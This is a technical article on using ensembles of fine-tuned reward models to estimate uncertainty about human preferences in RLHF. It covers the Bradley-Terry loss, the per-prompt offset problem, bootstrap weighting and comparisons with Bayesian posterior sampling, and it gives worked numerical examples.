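# Ensembles of fine-tuned reward models as an approximate posterior over reward functions

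## Reward models and the uncertainty that a single one hides

A reward model is a neural network that scores text, giving higher scores to text that people are likely to prefer. It is usually a language model with a new output layer. Developers train it on preference comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then use its scores in place of a rater's judgments, mostly to train or steer another language model. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task with some randomness between them. Users take the reward to be well established where the members' scores agree and uncertain where they differ widely. A more ambitious interpretation is that the members are samples from a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions after updating on the comparisons. That interpretation is open to doubt for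 language models, mainly because the members usually start as copies of one pre-trained network.

### From language model to reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model that writes good summaries of Reddit posts. Automatic measures of summary quality were poor, and people could not judge every draft the model produced in training, so the researchers built a network to predict people's judgements. They started with a language model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, and fine-tuned it on summaries written by people. On top of its layers, called the backbone, they added a reward head, a linear layer with random initial weights that turns the last hidden vector into a single number. They then trained this network on a dataset of 64,832 human choices between pairs of summaries.

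The main use of such a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model, here called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward higher-scoring responses. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy departs from its starting point, partly to keep its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. This departure is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current and starting policies' distributions over responses.

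Best-of-n needs no further training; it samples n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 10 for n = 60,000.

A reward model can also help decide which comparisons people should label next, a practice known as active learning. This is attractive because labels are expensive. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work.

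Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both search for texts with high scores, and some texts score high only because the reward model is wrong about them. If the search goes too far, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in a synthetic set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters and labelled the comparisons. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels and optimized against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. Under best-of-n, it followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it peaked at d = α/(2β). As Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the gold model is much larger than the proxies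 to mimic human preferences, which no finite network captures in full.

Gao and colleagues also calculated how much of this effect could come from simple noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, in proportion to the variances of the gold score and the noise. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is illusory. But the gold score would still never fall under this assumption. Since it did fall, the errors of real reward models must not fit the assumption, and an average error rate is a poor guide to how far to trust the score of an unusual text.

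More comparison data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the achievable gain from M comparisons. The limit grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. They then trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score reached under best-of-n closely followed √log M, although for the smallest proxy log M fitted nearly as well. Over that range, the number of labels grows 500-fold but √log M grows by only about 40 percent. A developer who cannot buy enough labels to make the scores accurate everywhere would therefore benefit from knowing where they are likely to be wrong.

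### The loss and its undetermined constant

Training needs a rule that connects scores to labels. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ it sets

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which maps any difference to a number between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*: the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Equivalently, it means minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the average over the dataset of

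−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ the other one.

Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of an article, giving A 1.2 and B 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69 percent chance that a rater prefers A. The loss on this comparison is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chooses A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater chooses B. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a surprising label changes the weights more than an expected one.

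That calculation used only the difference of 0.8, so scores of 6.2 and 5.4 would have given the same probability and loss. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note that for any reward function r, the function r(x, y) + C(x) fits the comparisons equally well, where C(x) is any quantity that depends only on the prompt. This is harmless for a single reward model, because best-of-n picks the same response whatever C(x) is, but in an ensemble it can make the spread of scores useless as a measure of uncertainty. If one member gives the two summaries scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and another gives them 6.2 and 5.4, both make identical predictions about which summary any rater will prefer. Yet the standard deviation of their scores on each summary is about 3.5, several times the difference between the summaries' scores.

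Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the arbitrary constant C(x) for each prompt by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻). For a fixed difference of 0.8, the penalty pulls both members' rewards to 0.4 and −0.4. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes the same term and describes it as a step practitioners often overlook. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished reward model so that the reference summaries averaged zero, but this removes only one constant for the whole dataset and leaves the variation from prompt to prompt. Gleave and Irving instead computed the spread of the predicted preference probabilities, where C(x) cancels.

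### Two reward functions that fit the same data

C(x) does not affect predictions about raters, but a limited dataset can also leave undetermined parts of the reward function that do. Suppose that in every labelled comparison the longer summary was also the more accurate one, and that raters chose it 88 percent of the time. Write L = 1 for a long summary and A = 1 for an accurate one, with 0 otherwise, so that each comparison sets a summary with L = A = 1 against one with L = A = 0. The reward function r = 2A fits the raters' choices because σ(2) is about 0.88. So does r = 2L, and so does any mixture aA + bL with a + b = 2. All of these functions have the same loss on every comparison, so we could not distinguish them even with a million more comparisons of the same sort.

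The two reward functions disagree when a policy writes a new kind of text, such as a long, inaccurate summary. Compared with a short, accurate summary, the long one wins 12 percent of the time under r = 2A, which rewards accuracy, and 88 percent of the time under r = 2L, which rewards length.

Real preference data have milder versions of this problem. The policies of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred those summaries to the reference ones by about 5 percent. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. On the two preference datasets, the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation below one percentage point, but their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected as best. They call this underspecification, meaning that the training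 data determine how the models behave on familiar text, while their behaviour on other text depends on chance.

The example separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, such as raters who disagree or slip, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which reward function is right, and the right data would remove it. The variance of a label splits exactly into these two parts. The epistemic part is the variance of the predicted probability p across the plausible reward functions, and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over them. With r = 2A and r = 2L equally plausible, the split for three comparisons looks like this, where each probability is the chance that a rater prefers the summary named first:

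| Comparison | p under r = 2A | p under r = 2L | Average p | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate against short and inaccurate | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Two summaries alike in length and accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Long and inaccurate against short and accurate | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.145 |

The average prediction is 0.50 both for the pair of similar summaries and for the pair that sets length against accuracy. Raters are split over the similar summaries, and more labels would only confirm that. A few labels on the other pair would largely settle whether raters care about accuracy or length. A single reward model might learn r = A + L, in which case it outputs 0.50 for both pairs and doesn't distinguish them. It might instead learn r = 2L and predict with a confident probability of 0.88 that raters prefer the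 long, inaccurate summary.

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. Epistemic uncertainty is computed as a variance across settings, so with only one setting it is always zero. A predicted probability near 0.5 expresses label noise as estimated by that one reward function. This noise is considerable. In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons. As *RewardUQ* points out, the Bradley-Terry model places all of this randomness in the label and treats the reward as a fixed function. Under that assumption, any remaining doubt about the reward is epistemic, which justifies treating disagreement among ensemble members as epistemic uncertainty. Some reward models output a variance along with each score, but that variance represents noise in the ratings, not epistemic uncertainty.

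### From small networks to copies of a large one

Christiano and colleagues brought ensembles into preference learning in 2017, when they trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between video clips a second or two long. They trained three reward predictors from scratch, each on its own bootstrap resample of the comparisons. For the robots, each predictor had just two layers of 64 units. To choose which pairs of clips to show people next, the researchers drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the predicted preferences varied most across the ensemble. With 700 human answers, the robots came close to the performance of robots trained on the true reward, but it is less clear how much this selection rule contributed. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks.

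A few months earlier, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) had proposed the general method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained about five networks on the same data, each with its own random initial weights and shuffling of the examples, and averaged their predictions. The uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of approximate Bayesian networks, and they rose on inputs unlike the training data. Resampling the data for each network made results worse, because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples and the random initial weights and shuffling already gave enough variety.

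Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles as a non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty, but others have interpreted them as Bayesian. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), for instance, describes an ensemble of reward networks as an approximation to the posterior over reward functions, and reports that different random seeds were "sufficient to produce a diverse set of reward functions".

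Those seeds set the starting weights of whole networks. In a reward model built from a language model, like that of Stiennon and colleagues, pre-training has already set nearly all of the up to 6.7 billion weights, and only the few thousand in the reward head start out random. Researchers use a pre-trained backbone because it needs far fewer comparisons than a network trained from scratch. A second, independent backbone would require another pre-training run, so it is cheaper to build five reward models from copies of the same one.

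Gleave and Irving built ensembles this way, giving each copy a new random head and fine-tuning every layer, and they suspected that saving data conflicts with keeping the members diverse. Fine-tuning saves data because the weights stay close to the pre-trained ones, but this also keeps the members close to one another. In the example of the summaries, suppose that length is easier than accuracy to read off the shared backbone. All five members may then learn something near r = 2L and predict a reward near 0.88 for the long, inaccurate summary, with almost no spread. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case in which every member of an insufficiently diverse ensemble gave a good score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

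## Building the ensemble from copied weights and new heads

Gleave and Irving start with a pre-trained language model, a set of preference comparisons and a chosen number of members n. They build the ensemble as follows:

1. Copy all the weights of the pre-trained model.
2. Replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that has random initial weights and a single output, the reward.
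3. Give each comparison a weight w of either 2 or 0, with probability one half each. Draw it independently for every comparison and every member.
4. Fine-tune every layer to minimize the sum over comparisons of −w log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Keep the same weights w in every epoch, meaning every pass through the data.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with fresh random draws until there are n members.

Stiennon and colleagues made a single reward model in much the same way, but without the data weights or the repetition. Statisticians call the combination of resampling and averaging bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. The result is a fine-tune ensemble, because all members start from the same pre-trained weights and differ only in what happens afterwards.

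### What differs between members

Five things can differ between two fine-tuning runs that start from the same backbone:

| Source of difference | What varies from member to member |
|---|---|
| Head initialization | The random starting weights of the reward head |
| Data order | Which comparisons share a training batch, and when each batch comes |
| Dropout | Which activations training sets to zero at each step |
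| Bootstrap | Which comparisons the member trains on |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate, if the developer varies them |

Gleave and Irving name head initialization and the bootstrap as their sources of diversity. Eisenstein and colleagues vary only the fine-tuning seed between members of a fine-tune ensemble. This seed determines random draws such as the batch order and the dropout masks. They used a dropout rate of 5 percent on the preference data and kept each model's best checkpoint on validation data, so members could differ in how long they trained.

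Neither group varied the hyperparameters within an ensemble. Varying them would add diversity, but a badly chosen learning rate can make a member worse on every text. Its disagreement with the others would then reflect poor tuning as well as a shortage of data.

The head is small, but its initialization affects every layer. The reward is r = v · h, where h is the last hidden vector and v holds the head's weights. The gradient of r with respect to h is v, so the first training steps adjust the backbone to push h along v for the preferred response and against v for the other. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so two members start by pushing identical backbones in almost unrelated directions. Gleave and Irving therefore expected the members' weights to differ at all layers by the end of training.

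Data order matters because training is short. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) point out in *Towards Reliable Alignment* that developers typically stop after one or two epochs to avoid overfitting. This leaves the optimization incomplete, so two runs that might have ended up close together with more training can still be some way apart.

### Weights of 2 or 0

An ordinary bootstrap draws N comparisons with replacement from a dataset of N, so each comparison may appear once, several times or not at all. Its number of appearances has mean 1 and variance 1 − 1/N. For large N, these counts behave almost like independent Poisson variables with mean 1, as *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) notes. Double-or-nothing weights, which are 2 or 0 with equal probability, have the same mean, (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and a variance of ((2 − 1)² + (0 − 1)²)/2 = 1.

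The variance of the data weights determines the spread across members. Suppose each member estimated something much simpler than a reward function, the average of N numbers whose variance is s². Reweighting the numbers would make the estimates vary across members with a variance of about s²/N times the variance of the weights. Weights of 2 and 0 have a variance of 1, so the variance of the estimates would be about s²/N, which is how much the average would vary if we collected a new dataset each time. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would halve the standard deviation. This result isn't guaranteed for a large network after a few epochs of training, but it explains why 2 and 0 were chosen over other pairs.

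Many other weights have mean 1 and variance 1. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) favours double-or-nothing weights because they have the smallest possible kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, and so give the most stable variance estimate. The differences between schemes are small, though. According to *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, the most accurate confidence intervals require weights with a skewness of 1, but double-or-nothing weights are symmetric and have a skewness of 0. Neither refinement matters much for an ensemble of five, because a standard deviation computed from five numbers is typically off by about a third.

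The bootstrap leaves each member only about half of the comparisons to train on, or some 46,000 of the 92,858 in Gleave and Irving's training set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already got worse results with the 63 percent of the data that an ordinary bootstrap leaves. In Gleave and Irving's experiments, the bootstrap did not significantly change the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

Step 4 keeps the weights fixed so that a comparison with weight 0 for a member is never used to train that member. If we drew new weights every epoch, a comparison's average weight over E epochs would have mean 1 but a variance of only 1/E. After ten epochs, each member would have trained on 99.9 percent of the comparisons at least once, so all members would have seen nearly the same data.

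Gleave and Irving drew the weights during the first epoch, which suits active learning because the dataset does not exist in advance. In their experiments, the algorithm chose comparisons one at a time during that epoch, and later epochs replayed them in shuffled order. Independent weights can be drawn as each comparison arrives, whereas an ordinary bootstrap requires the dataset size N in advance because its counts must add up to N.

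### Combining the scores

The simplest summary of an ensemble is the mean and standard deviation of the members' rewards for one response. *RewardUQ* uses these as the reward r and the uncertainty u, and forms the bounds r ± βu for a chosen β. It computes the variance with n − 1 in the denominator. To choose comparisons, Gleave and Irving instead used the variance of the members' preference probabilities.

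The two measures can differ enormously. Here three members score two summaries of the same article:

| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Difference | Probability that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Member 2 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Member 3 | −1.5 | −2.7 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation | 3.35 | 3.55 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

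All three members prefer A to B by similar margins, although their raw rewards differ enough to suggest almost total uncertainty about both summaries. Nearly all of that spread comes from the arbitrary constant C(x). We can remove it by subtracting each member's average reward for the two summaries, which is 1.5 for member 1, 4.8 for member 2 and −2.1 for member 3. The rewards become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 for A, and −0.5, −0.4 and −0.6 for B. The standard deviation is then 0.1 for each summary, and the variance for A falls from 11.2 to 0.01.

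The offsets also widen the bounds on preference probabilities calculated from the rewards. *RewardUQ* calculates the upper bound on the probability that a rater prefers A from the upper bound on A's reward and the lower bound on B's. It calculates the lower bound from the lower bound on A's reward and the upper bound on B's. With β = 1, the raw rewards in the example give a range of 0.003 to 0.9996, which excludes almost nothing, while the centered rewards give 0.69 to 0.77.

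Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the median and minimum across members become meaningless too. In the example, the minimum is member 3's reward for both summaries and the median is member 1's, so either rule ranks the summaries by a single member's rewards. On another prompt, with other constants, that could be a different member.

With their penalty on the sum of the paired rewards, each member's loss becomes

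−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

with η = 0.01 in their experiments on preference data. To see why this works, write the two rewards as m + d/2 and m − d/2, where m is their midpoint and d their difference. The first term depends only on d, and the second equals 4ηm². Minimizing the sum therefore brings m to zero without affecting d. Even a small η is enough when the offset is large. For member 2, with m = 4.8, the penalty would be 0.92, more than twice the cross-entropy loss of 0.37 if A is the preferred summary.

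The separation is exact only if each prompt has a single pair of responses. With three responses and all three pairs in the data, the midpoints cannot all be zero unless all three rewards are zero, so the penalty also shrinks the differences slightly. This is one reason to keep η small. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that members agree on the constant for a prompt outside the training data. For such a prompt, we can score several responses and subtract each member's own average, as in the example. Reward models trained on ratings of single texts, such as labels for factual consistency, have no free constant and need no correction.

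Preference probabilities need no centering, but they understate disagreement when all the members strongly prefer the same response. The logistic function flattens at both ends, and for small disagreements the standard deviation of the probability is roughly p(1 − p) times that of the reward difference. If three members put the difference between two responses at 3, 6 and 9, the standard deviation of the differences is 3. The corresponding probabilities are 0.953, 0.998 and 0.9999, and their standard deviation is only 0.03, which is less than in the table, where the members nearly agree.

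This is reasonable for choosing which comparisons to label, since all three members confidently predict the same answer. It is less suitable for reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward affects how strongly the policy changes, and where each response is scored without comparing it to another. A penalty on uncertain rewards therefore needs the spread of the rewards themselves, which must be centered before the spread is measured.

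### Ten heads on one frozen backbone

Banerjee and Gopalan found notable disagreement among ten reward heads on a shared backbone. They used Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google, and about 50,000 preference pairs. They first trained the whole network with one head until the loss reached 0.3, then added nine more heads, froze the backbone and trained all ten heads on the sum of their losses. They used the heads to score the preferred responses in the chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, and computed the variance of the ten rewards for each response. The variances ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in every part. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, give the same range and conclude that the disagreement reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences".

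These are variances of raw rewards. Neither paper describes a centering penalty or subtracts an offset before computing them, and there is good reason to expect offsets in this design. With a frozen backbone, the loss depends on a head v only through v · (h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden vectors of the two responses, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels. Each head's random starting weights along that common part can therefore remain after training and add an offset to its rewards.

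The heads also had little opportunity to change during training. Banerjee and colleagues trained them for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam-type optimizers, the usual choice, change a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so the total change is at most about 0.02. A common default initialization for a layer with 2,048 inputs draws weights at random between −0.022 and 0.022. If the heads started this way, a good part of each was still random after training.

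Both papers report a test of whether the heads differ only by a constant. The test measures the variance across heads of the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses, which cancels any offset. This variance was also substantial, so the heads are not shifted copies of one another. But the test cannot show how much of the 3 to 14 is offset. In the worked example, almost all of the three members' raw variance of 11 to 13 is offset, yet they would also pass because their reward differences have a nonzero variance of 0.04. The ratio of the variance of the difference to the variance of a single reward would be more informative. If there were no offsets and the heads' errors on the two responses were independent, this ratio would be about 2. A much smaller ratio would suggest offsets.

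Heads can also differ in scale. If one head gives every response three times the reward that another does, the two rank all responses identically but disagree on the rewards and the differences between them. The two papers report no rescaling. A common way to remove scale is to convert each member's rewards to z-scores by subtracting that member's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and Eisenstein and colleagues present their example rewards this way. But rescaling can discard information, because under the Bradley-Terry model a larger scale means more confident predictions, and members can disagree about confidence. At a minimum, the variance needs to be compared with the typical reward difference between a good and a bad response, since a variance of 4 is large if that difference is 1 but small if it is 10.

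The measurement therefore shows that ten heads trained on the same data score the same text quite differently, but not that they disagree to that extent about what people prefer. This matters in practice because the same team uses the raw variance to decide how far a policy may depart from its starting point on each response.

### Memory and compute

Sharing a frozen backbone saves disk space and training time. In Banerjee and colleagues' work, one Gemma-2B reward model takes up 9.34 GB on disk, so ten separately fine-tuned ones need about 90 GB. Ten heads on a shared backbone fit in about 9.34 GB and have 20,480 trainable weights in total. Training the single full model took 51 hours on four GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, and training the ten heads took another 7. At that rate, ten full models would take about 510 hours, or three weeks, compared with 58 hours for the shared version.

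Developers can train full members one after another, so peak memory during training is no higher than for a single reward model. Scoring takes more computation and memory because every member has to process every response, and the networks must either all stay in memory or be loaded one at a time. Best-of-n with 64 samples and five members requires 320 passes through a full network for each prompt, whereas heads on a shared backbone require 64. Sharing a frozen backbone limits diversity, however, because the heads can only weigh the same features differently, while full fine-tuning can change each member's features.

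## When an ensemble behaves like samples from a posterior

Gleave and Irving wanted to learn a distribution over reward models and used an ensemble to approximate it. The natural standard for judging that approximation is the Bayesian posterior given the same data. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a language model, but we can compute it for a small linear model and compare it with an ensemble.

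### The posterior and the points that replace it

Let θ stand for all the weights of a reward model and r_θ for the reward function they produce. A prior p(θ) describes what we believe about the weights before seeing any comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and raters label the comparisons independently, the posterior given a dataset D is

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ᵢ σ(r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)),

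where the product runs over the comparisons and ∝ means equal up to a constant factor. Minimizing the cross-entropy loss makes this product as large as possible but ignores p(θ).

Users care more about the reward function than the weights, and many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes no rewards. The posterior probability of a set of reward functions is the total posterior probability of all weights that produce a function in the set. Functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent offset C(x) also make the same predictions, so it is simplest to work with reward differences between two responses to the same prompt.

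To predict a new label, we average over the posterior:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, D) = ∫ σ(r_θ(x, y₁) − r_θ(x, y₂)) p(θ | D) dθ.

Bayesian model averaging predicts which of two responses is better by averaging over the posterior on reward functions. The standard deviation of the reward difference under that posterior measures our epistemic uncertainty about the pair, at least if some setting of the weights gives the true reward function. For an ensemble to behave like samples from the posterior, its disagreement about the pair would have to match that standard deviation.

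An ensemble replaces the posterior with n points of equal weight:

p(θ | D) ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ δ(θ − θⱼ),

where δ(θ − θⱼ) puts all its probability on the weights θⱼ of member j. The integral becomes the plain average of the members' predicted probabilities. As Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) point out in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, someone who had real posterior samples would do nearly the same computation. The difference lies in where the points come from.

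A handful of samples can give a rough estimate of the uncertainty about one pair of responses, because that uncertainty concerns a single number, even though five samples cannot describe a distribution over billions of weights. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument to justify ensembles of 5 to 10 networks. The argument works only if the members are close to posterior samples. If they aren't, adding members gives a more precise estimate of the wrong spread.

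### The case from predictive averages

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that deep ensembles, of the kind Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed, are a good way to do Bayesian model averaging. They treat the averaging as a problem of estimating an integral over the posterior accurately with few points, which need not be random samples from the posterior. If two settings of the weights fit the data equally well but produce nearly the same function, the second adds almost nothing to the average. A setting from another loss basin usually produces a different function, so it adds more. Many methods called Bayesian fit a simple distribution around one solution and sample only from that basin, whereas retraining from new random weights reaches several basins.

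Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a regression problem small enough that they could compute the predictive distribution almost exactly, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but reliable sampling method. They compared this reference with an ensemble of 50 independently trained networks and with variational inference, which here fitted a simple distribution within one basin. Between clusters of data points, the ensemble was about as uncertain as the reference, while variational inference was far too confident. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but extra samples made almost no difference to variational inference.

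Wilson and Izmailov also distinguish Bayesian averaging from combining models to get a more powerful one. Bayesian averaging assumes that a single hypothesis is right, and averages only because the data are not yet sufficient to identify it. As data accumulate, the posterior contracts onto one hypothesis. They expect a deep ensemble to contract in the same way, because every member has the same architecture and is trained to fit the same data.

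This is good evidence that an ensemble can approximate a posterior average, but the case is favourable because the networks started from independent random weights in every layer. Copies of one pre-trained backbone may all stay in one basin. Weighting the members equally is also a convenience. It weights each basin by how often training ends there rather than by its posterior probability mass, which depends on the basin's volume as well as its depth. Each member is also a single point, so it doesn't represent the variation inside its basin. When Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 samples around each trained solution, predictions on heavily corrupted images improved significantly over the plain ensemble's.

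### A recipe that gives exact samples

There is one setting in which training a network-like model with added randomness gives exact posterior samples. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for linear regression with normally distributed noise and a normal prior. To produce one member:

1. Draw weights θ̃ from the prior.
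2. Add fresh random noise to every target, with the same variance as the measurement noise.
3. Find the weights that minimize the squared error on the noisy targets plus a penalty on the squared distance from θ̃. The penalty's coefficient is the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

This approach is called sample-then-optimize. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) takes the name from earlier work by Matthews and colleagues.

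We can check the result by estimating a single number θ from N noisy measurements. Let the prior have mean 0 and variance τ², and let the noise have variance s². Define the precision of the data as a = N/s² and the precision of the prior as b = 1/τ². The posterior variance is then 1/(a + b). The recipe returns

(a × average of the noisy targets + b × θ̃) / (a + b).

Across members, the average of the noisy targets has variance 1/a and θ̃ has variance 1/b. The variance of the result is therefore (a²/a + b²/b)/(a + b)² = 1/(a + b), as required. With many weights, the same calculation works with matrices in place of a and b.

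The calculation also shows how much posterior variance is lost by leaving out the prior draw or the noise on the targets. The draw contributes a fraction b/(a + b) of the variance, and the noise contributes a/(a + b). Nearly all of the spread has to come from the noise where data are plentiful, and all of it has to come from the draw where there are no data. Pulling every member towards zero instead of towards its own draw removes the draw's contribution.

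Pearce and colleagues kept the pull toward a separate random anchor θ̃ for each member but left the targets unchanged, a method they call anchored ensembling. The ensemble's variance is b/(a + b) times the true posterior variance. If the data are three times as precise as the prior, the true posterior standard deviation is half of the prior's, and the anchored ensemble's is a quarter. The error disappears for any weight that the data don't constrain, and it hardly matters for a weight that they constrain tightly. It also disappears when the data determine one combination of the weights exactly and don't constrain the others. Length and accuracy in the earlier example come close to this, since the comparisons constrain only their sum. Pearce and colleagues show that a wider anchor distribution, with variance τ²(1 + a/b), would make the ensemble's spread match the posterior's everywhere. Setting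 that variance requires knowing a in advance for every direction, which is feasible only in simple models.

Preference labels are choices, so we cannot add a little normal noise to them. In their experiments, Osband and colleagues used the bootstrap in place of target noise. For reward models, this leads to the loss

−Σᵢ wᵢ log σ(r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)) + ‖θ − θ̃‖² / (2τ²),

where wᵢ is the member's bootstrap weight for comparison i. If the implementation averages the first term over the dataset, it must divide the second by the number of comparisons as well, or the prior becomes far too strong. With a logistic loss, the samples are only approximately right even for a linear model.

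Ordinary ensembles leave out the pull toward an anchor and often the bootstrap as well. Gleave and Irving use bootstrap weights but describe no anchor or other prior term. Their members start from random heads, which would act as draws from a prior only if the scale of the starting weights matched our prior beliefs and training preserved those weights to the right degree.

### One hundred comparisons and two features

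Suppose a frozen backbone represents each summary by its accuracy and formality, and the head computes r = θ₁ × accuracy + θ₂ × formality. The dataset has 100 comparisons. In each, one summary is one unit more accurate and the two are equally formal, so the feature difference is (1, 0). Raters chose the more accurate summary 75 times. θ₁ and θ₂ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now consider two new summaries with a feature difference of (0.6, 0.8), so one is both more accurate and more formal. Their reward difference is 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂.

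The comparisons contain no information about formality, so the posterior standard deviation of θ₂ is still 1. The posterior for θ₁ peaks at 1.04. Its curvature there is about 20.3 (100 × 0.74 × 0.26 from the data plus 1 from the prior), which gives a standard deviation of 1/√20.3 = 0.22. The posterior spread of the reward difference is √(0.6² × 0.22² + 0.8² × 1²), or about 0.81.

In a plain ensemble, each member draws its initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 and runs gradient descent on all 100 comparisons until the loss stops falling. Every member ends at θ₁ = log 3 = 1.10, because σ(1.10) = 0.75. The gradient for θ₂ is always zero, so θ₂ stays at its initial value. The spread across members on the new pair is therefore only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, a tenth of the posterior spread.

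With weights of 2 or 0, each member ends at θ₁ = log(W/L), where W is the total weight of the comparisons that the more accurate summary won and L is the total weight of those it lost. The standard deviation of θ₁ is now approximately √(1/75 + 1/25) = 0.23. The spread for the new pair rises to √(0.6² × 0.23² + 0.08²) = 0.16, which is still a fifth of what it should be.

The same approximations give the spread of the reward difference for other pairs and for anchored members:

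| | Differ in accuracy, (1, 0) | Differ in formality, (0, 1) | New pair, (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Plain ensemble | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Bootstrap | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Anchors drawn from the prior | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Anchors and bootstrap | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Bootstrapping corrects the accuracy column because it imitates collecting a new dataset. But reweighting the dataset can't produce a comparison between summaries that differ in formality, so uncertainty about formality has to come from outside the data. In an ensemble without anchors, its only source is the initialization. Raising the head's initial standard deviation to 1 would bring the bootstrapped ensemble's spread for the new pair to 0.81. Raising it to 3 would bring the spread to 2.4, which is three times too large. A developer couldn't use the training loss to choose between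 these values.

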